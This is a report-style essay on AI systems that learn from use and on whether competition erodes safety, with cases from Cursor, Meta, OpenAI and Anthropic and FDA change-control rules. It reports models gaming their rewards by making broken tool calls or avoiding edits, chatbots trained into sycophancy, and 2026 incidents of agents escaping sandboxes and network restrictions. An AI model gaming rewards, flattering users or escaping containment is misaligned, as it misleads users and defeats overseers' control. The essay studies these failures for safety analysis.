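Composer sometimes produced a broken tool call, a command that the software could not carry out. Cursor at first discarded these examples from the training data, so Composer was penalized for attempting a task and failing, but not for producing a broken call. It learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples and counting them as failures.

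In the second case, part of Composer's reward depended on the quality of the code it wrote, so it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Suppose a good edit earns 1 and a bad one earns −1. An edit with a 40 per cent chance of being good has an expected reward of −0.2, so the model does better by asking the user a question, which earns 0. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification, and its rate of editing began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate. The zero reward for doing nothing was deliberate in Tab, where Cursor wanted fewer suggestions, but in Composer it had the unintended effect of discouraging edits.

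Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch. In a simulator, a cheating model gets a higher score, whereas real users notice that their work isn't getting done. This is plausible for a tool that stops editing code. But they add that the reward must capture what users want, and even then, users noticing problems would not protect anyone else.

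Simulation has similar problems. While training Composer 2 in simulated sessions, Cursor's researchers saw it start to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments, or to ignore every tool except the command line. They added rewards to correct such habits.

### What a longer safety check would cost

Live training depends on fresh data. In its standard form, the policy gradient method adjusts the weights in the direction

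∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)],

where J is the average reward, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action. E is an average over the current model's own behaviour. After an update, the old records describe the previous model. They may be full of mistakes that the new model no longer makes and contain few examples of what it does instead. Jackson and colleagues warn that training Composer on such records would be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

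Adding a safety check to every cycle therefore delays both the release and the data for the next cycle. At five hours per cycle, Cursor can release about 34 versions a week. An extra hour of testing per cycle would reduce that to 28, and an extra day to about 6. If every update helps equally, a month's progress would take nearly six months with the day-long check. Cursor could continue training while the check ran, but users would still have the older version, so about five successive updates would rely on increasingly stale data. The same delay would slow Tab more, because releasing a version and collecting the next batch of data takes only 1.5 to 2 hours there.

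Jackson and colleagues do not break down the five hours, so how long Cursor's current tests take is unknown. Automated tests can run in parallel, so a larger set mainly needs more computing power. A check that requires people to use the model for a day is much harder to speed up. Cursor could run the quick tests on every version and have people examine every tenth one while releases continued. A fault that only people would notice might then affect users for two days or more, but learning would hardly slow down.

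Checks may also slow learning less as coding assistants take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect future users to return only every few hours or less often. Each cycle would then be longer even without a check, so a check of the same length would slow learning by a smaller proportion.

### Other products that learn from use

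Cursor now belongs to a company trying to catch up with its AI competitors. SpaceX, which owns the Grok chatbot, completed the purchase in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026). The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor* gives the price as $60 billion and reports that Elon Musk told Cursor's staff that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind. The product became Grok Build in November, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026). Jackson and colleagues described the five-hour cycle before the sale, so it may have changed since.

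Grok reportedly began to learn from use in early 2026. Doolpa's *xAI Launches Grok 4.20* (2026) describes weekly updates based on how people use the model, and Aigazine adds that each update goes through an A/B test before release. Both descriptions of the design are second-hand, and neither includes measurements of what the updates achieved. A weekly cycle would leave much more time for safety checks than Cursor's, and adding a day to it would reduce the number of updates by only an eighth.

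Recommendation systems provide better figures. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares training a video recommender at Kuaishou on viewers' actual reactions with training it on a reward model, a program that predicts those reactions. The recommender could find and exploit the reward model's errors. Training on actual reactions increased watch time by 0.610 per cent, compared with 0.537 per cent for the reward model. The small gap suggests that a company could train its system on predicted reactions for a while without falling far behind its competitors.

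### What Meta's users loved

Meta measured what happens when a chatbot learns to please its users. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can mark a response with a heart, called a Love reaction. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose this signal partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to still be using the chatbot in the second week. Only about one message in a thousand gets a heart, so the researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which responses would. They then trained three versions of the chatbot with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but different weights on predicted hearts. In a live A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts:

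| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight (0.1) | High weight (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in Love reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness scores come from a separate reward model based on expert ratings, not from live users. The version with the high weight got about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000. The moderate version's gain is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 per cent to almost 19 per cent.

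People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The high-weight version sometimes ended conversations unnecessarily and repeated its goodbye every time the user wrote again. Both versions that weighted hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

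Safety scores fell somewhat in both versions. Users rarely give hearts to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model scored even proper refusals lower. Filtering the training data barely helped, and Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to limit the decline.

The reward model was also useful as a safeguard. For ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual changes in Love reactions. Meta could therefore predict whether users would like a version less before exposing anyone to it. A similar predictor for harm would need reliable examples of harm, and users do not mark those with a button as they do the responses they love.

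Some users also give misleading feedback on purpose. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew Tay, a Twitter chatbot, within about a day of its launch after users got it to post racist and abusive messages. These users were trying to break Tay, unlike the users whose sincere feedback taught later chatbots to flatter. A staged release could have kept the damage small, but Tay did not have one.

### OpenAI's flattering update

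OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 went wrong in a similar way and affected far more people. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresh data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting raters' quirks instead of giving better answers, so sycophancy can be a form of reward hacking.

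The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the unease of a few testers. It launched the update and later said this was "the wrong call".

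The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, and training had just used the ratings as a reward. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. The testers' judgement was more independent of the reward, but it was not quantified.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday.

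Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) of *The New York Times* interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that staff called the update HH. Four employees said users in the A/B test were more likely to return to HH every day, a measure that had become important to the company. Three said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up an internal discussion channel about its sycophancy. According to OpenAI's review, testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was, but in both, OpenAI launched the update because users liked it.

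OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022. Waiting for such a test would have slowed OpenAI less than it would have slowed Cursor. OpenAI released five major updates in about a year, or one roughly every ten weeks, so a week's delay would have lengthened that interval by a tenth. OpenAI has since promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B results are good, and to try some updates on volunteers first. Its review gives no estimate of how much time these steps would add. Experts told Fortune (2025) that sycophancy affected the whole industry and that a full solution would require substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

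The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI returned to GG, a version from late March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI did not want to go further back and lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG remained the default until GPT-5 replaced it in August.

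### Harm that the tests did not measure

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Families have sued OpenAI, as a later section discusses. These cases do not show how much harm HH or GG caused, because reporters cannot observe how the same people would have done with a different version.

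OpenAI could have tested this more directly, but in the spring of 2025 it was not searching conversations for signs of distress. After releasing GPT-5, it estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 560,000 people. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so we can't tell from this estimate whether GPT-5 reduced the problem. By the rule of thumb used for the online shop, an A/B test would need about 2.4 million users per version to reliably detect a 10 per cent rise in a problem this rare. ChatGPT has enough users for such a test, but a harmful version would reach millions of people before the result was clear.

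One safeguard came late for a different reason. In a joint study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, OpenAI's safety researchers found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. The researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company didn't take up the idea for months. It returned to the idea after reports of severe harm.

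### The "Code Orange" memo

GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users thought it was cold. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's internal messages, who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of ChatGPT was not connecting with users. The goals in a linked memo included increasing daily active users by 5 per cent by the end of the year.

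The message is good evidence of what a senior manager believed, but it does not measure how many users the safeguards drove away. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, and Built In reports that users also complained about its basic mathematics. To isolate their effect, OpenAI would have to compare two versions of GPT-5 that differed only in the safeguards. The published accounts include no such comparison.

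Also in October, Altman announced that ChatGPT could have more personality again and that adults would be allowed to have erotic conversations with it. He said OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Gizmodo mentions the memo and the looser restrictions together, and Built In concludes that market position now outweighs safety at OpenAI. That conclusion rests largely on timing. The parts of the memo that employees described set a usage target and included no instruction to weaken safeguards.

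Two months later, under growing pressure after Google released Gemini 3, Altman declared a "Code Red" to improve ChatGPT. Fortune (2025), citing The Information, reported that OpenAI would postpone other projects, including its advertising plans, so the documented cost of competition in this case was delayed revenue.

### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested, and within days Altman said paying customers could keep GPT-4o. In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced it would retire the model on February 13, because only 0.1 per cent of users still chose it each day.

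*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates that this was about 100,000 people. The share probably understates how many people had liked the model, since by then users had to pay for it and select it themselves. Some of those who remained said that GPT-5.2 was colder, partly because of added safeguards that discouraged close relationships with the chatbot. Viewers sent thousands of messages about GPT-4o during a live podcast with Altman, and some users tried to build their own copies of the model.

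OpenAI said that feedback from users who preferred GPT-4o's warmth had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let people choose a friendlier tone. This is another way for a company to learn from its users, but it gives the most weight to those who complain, and people harmed by a flattering chatbot may be among those who most want it back.

OpenAI did not reverse its decision a second time, although it let business and education customers use GPT-4o in their own custom chatbots until April 3. If everyone who still chose GPT-4o had left ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost 0.1 per cent of its daily users, a fiftieth of the increase the October memo called for. The share of revenue at risk was larger, because these users were paying customers.

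## Whether firms have cut safety when rivals pressed them

An investigator who wants to show that competition made a firm less careful has to establish that the firm reduced a safeguard, that it did so because of rivals, and that it would otherwise have kept the safeguard. An accident doesn't establish any of this, because careful firms also have accidents and careless firms may never have had the safeguard. A memo can show that a manager was worried about competitors, but managers in competitive industries nearly always are, even when they decide to spend more on testing.

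Uber clearly cut a safety measure when it removed the second operator from its test cars. There is good evidence that it was under pressure from rivals, but it might have removed the operator even without that pressure, to save wages. OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users is a weaker example, because OpenAI had no release test for flattery that it could have cut.

The third condition is the hardest to meet, since nobody can observe the same firm at the same moment both with and without its rivals. Researchers can approximate this comparison by studying many similar firms with different numbers of competitors. This takes detailed records over many years, which exist for car inspections and air travel but which AI companies don't publish.

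### Garages that pass dirty cars

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private businesses, mostly garages, to carry it out. Garages have a reason to be lenient, because they also earn money from repairs, and drivers whose cars failed were 11 per cent less likely to return the next year. The state fixes the price of the test, so garages cannot compete on price.

Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million vehicle tests at 11,423 testing stations from 2007 to 2010. A station's pass rate was 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional station within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The difference was 0.09 points after adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's make, model, age and mileage. Because 7 cars in 100 failed, a rise of 0.07 points means that about one in every hundred cars that should have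 failed passed. The first nearby rival had about three times the average effect.

Stations that are close together might pass more cars for reasons other than competition, such as mechanics learning from each other. The researchers therefore looked at 442 stations that test only their owners' vehicles, such as police cars, and have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations did not rise with the number of nearby stations. Competition also did not raise the pass rate for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

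A mechanic can hide a fault from the test by erasing the car's stored data, but this also resets several of the car's self-checks, which take time on the road to complete. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 may take the test with two self-checks incomplete, and newer cars with only one, so this works better on the older cars. Each extra rival raised the older cars' pass rate by about 0.25 points and had almost no effect on the newer cars' rate. If competition had simply led garages to do better repairs, the newer cars' pass rate should have risen too.

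New stations responded most strongly to competition. With no rivals nearby, a station in its first year passed a slightly smaller share of cars than an established one. But each nearby rival raised a new station's pass rate by about 0.29 percentage points, four times the effect on established stations, so new stations were the more lenient when there were five or more rivals nearby. Two-fifths of new stations closed within a year, and their stronger response fits the race model's prediction that weak competitors take the least care.

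The study comes close to meeting all three conditions. It infers cheating from pass rates instead of observing it. Garages also choose where to open, so an unmeasured difference between locations could affect pass rates. However, to explain the findings, that difference would have to affect older cars but not newer ones, and ordinary drivers but not owners of luxury cars.

Manufacturers may respond in a similar way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study of cars' emissions on the road that found more cheating where competition was fiercer. The researchers measured competition by each carmaker's market share and by the number of close substitutes for each model.

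In the New York case, the customer wanted the safeguard to fail and other people breathed the pollution. Customers of some AI products also want a safeguard to fail, since many users prefer a chatbot that flatters them. But a passenger in a self-driving taxi wants the brakes to work, although pedestrians still depend on the company's care.

### Airlines short of money

Competition could also reduce safety indirectly, by leaving firms with less money to spend on it. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) tested whether less profitable firms are less safe, using data on 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. It compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) in the previous year. An accident can lower the margin in the year it happens, so using the previous year's margin avoids mistaking that effect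 for a cause.

Rose found that an operating margin 7.6 percentage points higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This basic estimate narrowly misses statistical significance at the 95 per cent level. But the effect became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, so a tendency for some airlines to have managers who were good at both profit and safety is unlikely to explain the result.

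The link was strongest for the smaller airlines in the sample, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests this may be because large airlines can raise money more easily or because regulators watch them more closely.

Rose measured profits, though, not the number or strength of rivals. In 1978 the United States stopped controlling airlines' routes and fares, which exposed airlines to much more competition. Rose found no rise in accident risk afterwards, which suggests that competition by itself did not make flying more dangerous. But federal safety rules stayed in force, and they may have prevented airlines from responding to competition by cutting maintenance or training.

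A later study suggests that firms in financial trouble are not always less careful about safety. It covered 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and, according to Brigham Young University, found them safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Each 10 per cent deviation from an airline's profit goal went with a 7 per cent lower chance of an accident. Airlines close to their goal were the most likely to have an accident, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they reached it.

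### Where competition made services safer

Bennett and colleagues themselves cite work in which competition improved health outcomes, and England's National Health Service is a well-known example. In 2006 it began to let patients choose their hospital for planned treatment, at prices the government fixed. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) found that deaths after heart attacks then fell faster where hospitals had more rivals nearby. The researchers used these deaths as a sign of a hospital's general quality because few people choose a hospital during a heart attack, but critics disputed that step.

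Prices were fixed for both the hospitals and the New York garages, so both had to compete on quality. Competition seems to have given customers more of what they wanted, which was survival for patients and a passing result for drivers. Competition should therefore improve safety when customers can recognise safety and are the ones at risk. Even then, firms may not compete over it openly. Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, notes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety and attributes this to market failures that leave mainstream airlines offering much the same level of it.

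The kind of competition also matters. Thanassoulis (2022) shows in a theoretical model that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. That response may differ between decisions that carry the same risk. For example, an engineer may find it easier to skip one of many automated tests than to send out a car with no one watching the road.

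### Shorter tests at OpenAI

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days (Semafor, *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*, 2025). The report, based on eight people familiar with the matter, also described the tests as less thorough (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023 but sometimes less than a week for newer models, a change one current tester called "reckless".

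Given the eight sources, testing time probably fell, but it is less clear that safety fell by as much. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the report, says that the company now improves its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. A small update to a familiar model may need less testing than GPT-4 did, and automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the shortened tests, OpenAI's spokesperson referred it to the updated framework.

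The evidence for a link to competition is mainly timing. The news accounts describe OpenAI as trying to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI, but they don't describe it dropping a particular test because a competitor was about to release a model. Meeting the third condition would also require evidence that OpenAI would have kept the longer tests if those companies had been further behind.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

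In the same framework, OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons, into two levels. A model that reaches the "High" level must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the "Critical" level must also have them during development. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says, "we may adjust our requirements".

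OpenAI set four conditions for using this clause. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed. It would also announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the clause drew criticism at the time. In its 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI confirmed that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

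The argument for the clause is reasonable for dangerous instructions but much weaker for accidents. If anyone can already get such instructions from a rival's model, OpenAI prevents little harm by withholding them, and it may lose customers to a less careful company. But a second company whose software deletes customers' files or crashes cars adds new victims, however many the first has already harmed. The argument is also much weaker for learning in use, because each company's trials create their own risk.

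If several companies adopted such a clause, the least careful could also lead the others to lower their standards. Suppose three companies each test a model for 30 days, and a fourth releases a comparable one after 5 days of testing. Each of the three could cut its tests to 10 days and still be more careful than the fourth. OpenAI's condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI itself would decide whether the condition was met.

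Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy was to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, whatever its competitors did. It then dropped that commitment, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the world could end up less safe. The Next Web reported that a November 2026 statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and cited the decision among its reasons.

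Anthropic's decision meets the second condition better than most of the evidence about AI companies, because the company itself cited other developers' behaviour as a reason. However, Anthropic gave up a promise about a future situation, which makes a later cut in safety easier but doesn't show that it ran fewer tests or released a model it would otherwise have held back.

### The pauses of 2026

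Later in 2026, both companies slowed down, although doing so put them at some disadvantage. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model because of its hacking abilities.

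OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models the company intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI gave the Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible abilities as its reasons. It used the time to isolate its training systems from the internet and extend its monitoring, and reported "great cost and delays to frontier research".

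OpenAI also reported that one safeguard, monitoring, used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, a laboratory that adds this monitoring can do about a sixth less of that work. A competitor that skipped the monitoring would avoid this substantial, permanent loss of capacity.

OpenAI paused training a second time in September, after an agent in training got around the company's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and the company abandoned that training run. It said in a statement that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI later said the pause lasted from September 20 to October 1.

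Altman argued that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). He expected the shift to have disadvantages but thought it worthwhile to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). Maintaining that confidence is partly a commercial concern, since a company that loses it may also lose customers and face stricter laws.

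After reviewing more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests in July and August, Anthropic also disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had escaped from misconfigured test environments and reached real outside systems, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. In response, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what people intend). He said no incident had prompted this delay. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

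The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December 2026 that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about 6 per cent of its length. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued in the meantime, so much of the work towards later models could still go ahead. If the estimate is right, Anthropic gave up little of its position in the long-term race, and society gained little extra time to prepare. The commercial cost may have been larger, because customers who wanted a new model might have gone elsewhere for six weeks.

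These pauses are evidence against the claim that competition always prevents a leading company from slowing down. They are weaker evidence against the race model, in which firms with close rivals still take some care. OpenAI might have paused for months if no rival had been close behind. It was also under pressure from lawmakers and technical experts, according to Condon, and its systems had just attacked another company. A firm facing such pressure may add safeguards mainly to limit the damage to itself.

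OpenAI still regards competition as an obstacle. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman credited competition with driving progress and giving people choice, but proposed shared safety standards. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the post said that OpenAI's pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and argued that a laboratory holding back alone can lose ground. Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Tells OpenAI Staff Company May Slow Cutting-Edge AI Development* (2026) reported that Altman had already told staff in August that the company might slow down and hoped to coordinate with other laboratories. This argument suits companies because it excuses them from acting alone, but it agrees with the models of Gan and of Askell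 and colleagues.

### How far these decisions apply to learning in use

Most of these decisions concerned how companies train new models and when they release them. Neither of OpenAI's pauses concerned live trials of its products. OpenAI kept working on its customer-facing products during the August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). 北京商报 reported that the September pause covered only internal research and left ChatGPT running normally.

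The reports that OpenAI cut safety testing from months to days are more relevant. A company that updates a product from its users' reactions has to test every update before release, so a habit of shortening tests would affect all of them. But the reports concerned major new models, which OpenAI tests for dangers such as help with biological weapons. They don't show whether it also spent less time checking routine updates to ChatGPT.

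The pauses are also relevant to systems that learn in use, because reinforcement learning involves exploration, and in July some of the actions that OpenAI's agents tried harmed an outside company. Isolating the agents from the internet limits their exploration to prevent external harm. This shows that a leading company will accept a considerable delay to contain exploration that has caused a public incident. A company may be less willing to do so in live trials, where stopping exploration could also mean withholding improvements that customers are waiting for.

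### Grading the evidence

| Case | Safeguard reduced | Link to rivalry | Evidence that rivalry cut safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York test stations | Very probably | Shown by comparing stations with and without customers to lose | Strong |
| US airlines | Not observed, but accidents rose when profits fell | Not measured, and no rise in risk after deregulation | Weak, though moderate for financial pressure |
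| Uber's second operator | Yes | Internal documents and staff accounts of pressure | Moderate |
| OpenAI's tests in 2025 | Probably | Timing and reporters' interpretation | Weak |
| OpenAI's clause on rivals | No, but it permits a reduction | Stated in the clause | Strong only for the promise being conditional |
| Anthropic's pause commitments | A promise about the future | Stated by the company | Moderate for the promise, none for safeguards in use |
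| Pauses and delays in 2026 | No, both companies added safeguards | Both acted despite close rivals | Some evidence against a strong effect |

Better data could settle the question for AI companies. For every update, a researcher would need to know how long the company tested it, which checks it skipped, what share of users saw it first, how much loss the company was prepared to accept, and how long any rollback took. The researcher would also need to know when competitors released similar products, to compare the company's safeguards before and after each release.

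A simple comparison over time could mislead, because automation might shorten tests at every company. The researcher could correct for this by also tracking a product that gained no new rival. Suppose a company tests updates to its coding assistant for ten days before a competitor appears and six days afterwards. Over the same period, tests of its translation tool, which has no new rival, fall from ten days to nine. If automation affected both products equally, competition would account for three of the four lost days. Software that a company builds only for its own staff would be an even better comparison, because it has no customers to lose. The same was true of the New York stations that tested only police cars and other fleet vehicles.

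The researcher would still have to check whether the shorter tests were worse. If the six-day tests caught as many planted faults as the ten-day tests had, the company would have become faster without becoming less careful. Looking at the months before the competitor's release would also help, because a company that expects a rival may start to hurry early.

Products that learn in use would suit a study of whether competition leads firms to cut safety, because they can be updated often. OpenAI made about five major updates to GPT-4o in a year, too few to distinguish a rival's effect from chance. At the rate Cursor described in March 2026, a coding company could release more than 1,700 versions in a year, including hundreds before a competitor arrived and hundreds after. Companies keep the records needed for this study confidential, but a regulator could require them, and some may become public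 through lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI.

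## Rules for systems that change after approval

In medicine and some other fields, a firm needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a product, and the approval normally covers a fixed product. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a medical device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged in use. A maker that wants to change the device significantly generally has to apply again. This suits an artificial hip better than software that learns. Requiring an application for every update slows learning to the pace of the regulator's reviews. But if firms can update without applying, the product in use may soon differ from the one the regulator examined, in ways nobody outside the firm has checked.

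Banning updates and allowing them unchecked can both hurt patients. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained each model to find collapsed lungs using chest X-rays from one of three US hospitals, then tested it at the other two. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One model scored about 0.84 at its own hospital but 0.645 at another. After they retrained it on 5,000 images from the second hospital, its score there rose to 0.883, but its score at the first fell to 0.691. Across all six pairings of original and new hospitals, retraining raised the score at the new hospital by 0.075 on average and lowered it at the original one by 0.176. A ban on updates would have left the second hospital with a poor model, and updating the model everywhere without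 checks would have harmed patients at the first.

### What a maker can settle in advance

The FDA allows some changes after approval under a predetermined change control plan. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, the FDA reviews them together with the device, and the maker can then carry them out without applying again. Congress wrote this arrangement into law in 2022. The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), calls for a description of the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. The guidance is not binding, but the law requires makers to apply for significant changes outside a plan.

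Under the FDA's December 2024 version of the guidance, the maker should list a limited number of specific changes and say how often it expects to make them. It should also say whether all customers will receive the same version or each hospital will get its own. For each change, the maker should explain how it will collect new data and keep the test data separate from the training data. It should also specify what will prompt retraining, which scores the new version must reach, and how it will release the update, inform users and watch for problems.

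One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan lets the maker retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as the share of real emergencies it detects does not fall by more than a set margin. After retraining, the maker runs the agreed tests. If the new version passes, the maker records the results, updates the label, tells users and releases it. The FDA does not see the results before release. If the new version fails because of the change itself, the maker must record the failure and keep the old version.

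The maker should compare each new version with the original as well as with the last one. If the margin allows detection to fall by 5 percentage points and every update lowers it by 2, each version would pass a comparison with its predecessor, but after three updates the device would be 6 points worse than the one the FDA approved.

The FDA's other examples show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change its plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
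|---|---|---|
| Intensive care alarm | Fewer false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
| Skin lesion software for doctors | Use on more phones with adequate cameras | Use with a thermal camera, or sale to patients |
| Software that recommends ventilator settings | Better settings for one group of patients at particular hospitals | The same change, tested against a different standard from the one in the plan |
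| Software that checks feeding tubes on X-rays | Finding more misplaced tubes | Finding collapsed lungs as well |

The ventilator example shows that the maker must follow the agreed method even for a change that is on the list. Selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seek to have it seized or ask a court to stop sales.

A plan can include automatic software updates that no person approves individually. The FDA says it will consider such plans, but suggests that makers set clear limits on the range of automatic updates and discuss them with the agency first. In all six of its examples, the maker tests the change before release, and the device never explores by trying an uncertain setting on a patient to learn from the result.

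### Fibresolve's update

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, is an authorized device that has changed under a plan. It analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs, before they resort to a biopsy. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), several of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Version 1 uses only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and it falls back on version 1 if the lung measurement is missing.

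Under the plan, version 2 had to meet the same minimum standards as version 1 and show that it was no more than 10 percentage points worse. IMVARIA ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Version 2 identified 37 of the 83 patients with the disease, compared with 34 for version 1, and correctly cleared 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains could be due to chance, but the results ruled out a loss of more than 10 points, so version 2 passed.

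A slightly worse version could also have passed. A tighter margin would prevent that, but the number of patients needed rises with the square of the precision. To rule out a loss of more than 1 point, IMVARIA would have needed roughly a hundred times as many patients as the 300 in its test, nearly all of whom had already had surgery that confirmed their diagnosis. Regulators who want frequent updates therefore have to accept loose margins or find much larger test sets.

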